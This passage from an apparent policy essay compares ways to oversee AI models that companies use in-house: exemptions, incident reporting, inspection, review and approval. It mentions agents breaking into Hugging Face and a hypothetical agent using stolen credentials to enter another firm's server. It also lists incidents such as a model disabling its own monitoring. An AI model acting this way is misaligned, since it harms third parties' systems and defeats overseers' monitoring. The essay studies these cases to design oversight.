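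Recent federal practice has instead been unwritten. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restored limited access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after two weeks of negotiation. White House officials had first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the model's safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. When requirements are unwritten, a company has little idea what it must do, and the government has little to show a court.

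Duties should depend on what a model can do and how a company uses it, not on whether the company sells it. National laboratory corporations stayed exempt because they sold results instead of test kits. Toh (2026) argues in the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards should cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Charnock and colleagues offer a workable definition that covers any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the public can also use it.

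Oversight can still depend indirectly on sales, as it does under SB 53. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company that kept its models internal and sold almost nothing could avoid them. Anthropic's proposal would also cover a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The trade associations that wrote to California's legislators also objected to the revenue threshold because small developers can build risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

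Any exemption should have an end date. The FDA's exemption had none, so Congress could preserve it for decades by failing to agree. If an exemption lapses unless lawmakers renew it, a deadlock ends it, and the companies that benefit have to explain why they still need it. The date must be early enough that ending the exemption is still practical. For AI that probably means a year or two, because companies have quickly come to rely on their own models. Lawmakers could still extend the exemption, as the EU did when it postponed one of its conditions on in-house tests until the end of 2030, but they would have to do so openly.

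Regulators should collect incident reports before they require approval. The FDA planned to do this under its 2024 rule, but the lack of earlier reports had already weakened its case for the rule.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting one. California legislators narrowed several of SB 53's incident categories to cases of actual harm before passing the bill. OpenAI's plan would require reports only on incidents "involving deployed models". Less than six weeks after OpenAI published the plan, its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company said it had never released the model chiefly responsible. The submission in the German lobby register includes a request that the EU drop near-miss reporting altogether, although near misses may be the only warning before a serious accident.

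Vague definitions of reportable incidents also cause problems. The Business Software Alliance complained that an early draft of SB 53 would have required a company to report an employee who got access to a model through a clerical error and changed nothing. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), from the US agency NTIA, recommends the FDA's database of injury reports as a model for AI but warns of too many reports. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government had not settled which incidents count. Listing a few reportable incidents in the statute would avoid many of these problems. The list could include a model entering a system without permission, using credentials that nobody gave it, or disabling its own monitoring, whether in testing or in use.

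Lawmakers should also name one responsible regulator. At the federal level, neither the FDA nor CMS reviewed the clinical validity of most LDTs, and American AI policy could leave a similar gap. Tech Policy Press reported that a leaked draft of the White House order would have had the National Security Agency evaluate frontier models, while several other offices helped decide which models to include. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI wants a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate them. Other agencies could still help, but one agency should be accountable if a model goes unchecked.

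The order of these steps matters too. A draft federal bill would require companies to report incidents to federal regulators but would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. In its comments on a similar plan from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override state laws before a federal system can work.

### A model used in-house for five months

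Suppose a company's staff start using a new model on 1 February 2027. On 1 March the company lets the model change training code and run experiments for its successor. On 10 April an agent built on the model uses stolen credentials to enter another firm's server. Nobody is hurt and the other firm doesn't notice. The company's staff find the break-in on 20 April, and the company releases the model on 1 July.

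Five months is longer than the best-known real case. Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

California's law would reveal little. The company would send the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it set. It would probably not have to report the break-in, because nobody died or was injured.

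The table is based on four assumptions: companies must report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, inspectors publish a report each calendar quarter, an independent review or an approval decision takes 30 days, and a major new permission requires a new review.

| Option | What an outsider would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Company self-governance | Whatever the company puts in its release documents | 1 July |
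| Exemption with published conditions | That the model exists, and that it no longer qualifies | 1 February and 1 March, if the company is honest |
| Registration and incident reporting | The model's existence and tasks, its new permissions, and the break-in | 1 February, 1 March and 23 April |
| Inspection of the organisation | How staff use and monitor the model, and how they handled the break-in | Inspectors as it happens; the public on 31 March and 30 June |
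| Independent review of each major model | An expert opinion on the model, then another on its new permissions | 3 March and 31 March |
| Government approval before use | The company's evidence that the model is safe | 1 February, with staff starting on 3 March at the earliest |

Heavier forms of oversight do not always reveal more. Independent review and approval would show what experts thought the model might do, but only reporting and inspection would be sure to show what it did. The most useful date in the table for the firm with the compromised server is 23 April, when a regulator could warn it.

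That date depends on the company finding the break-in. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 break-in, which is longer than this whole example. If this company were as slow, a 72-hour deadline would make no difference, and the model would be on sale before anyone knew. Inspectors reading the company's records in April might find the break-in first.
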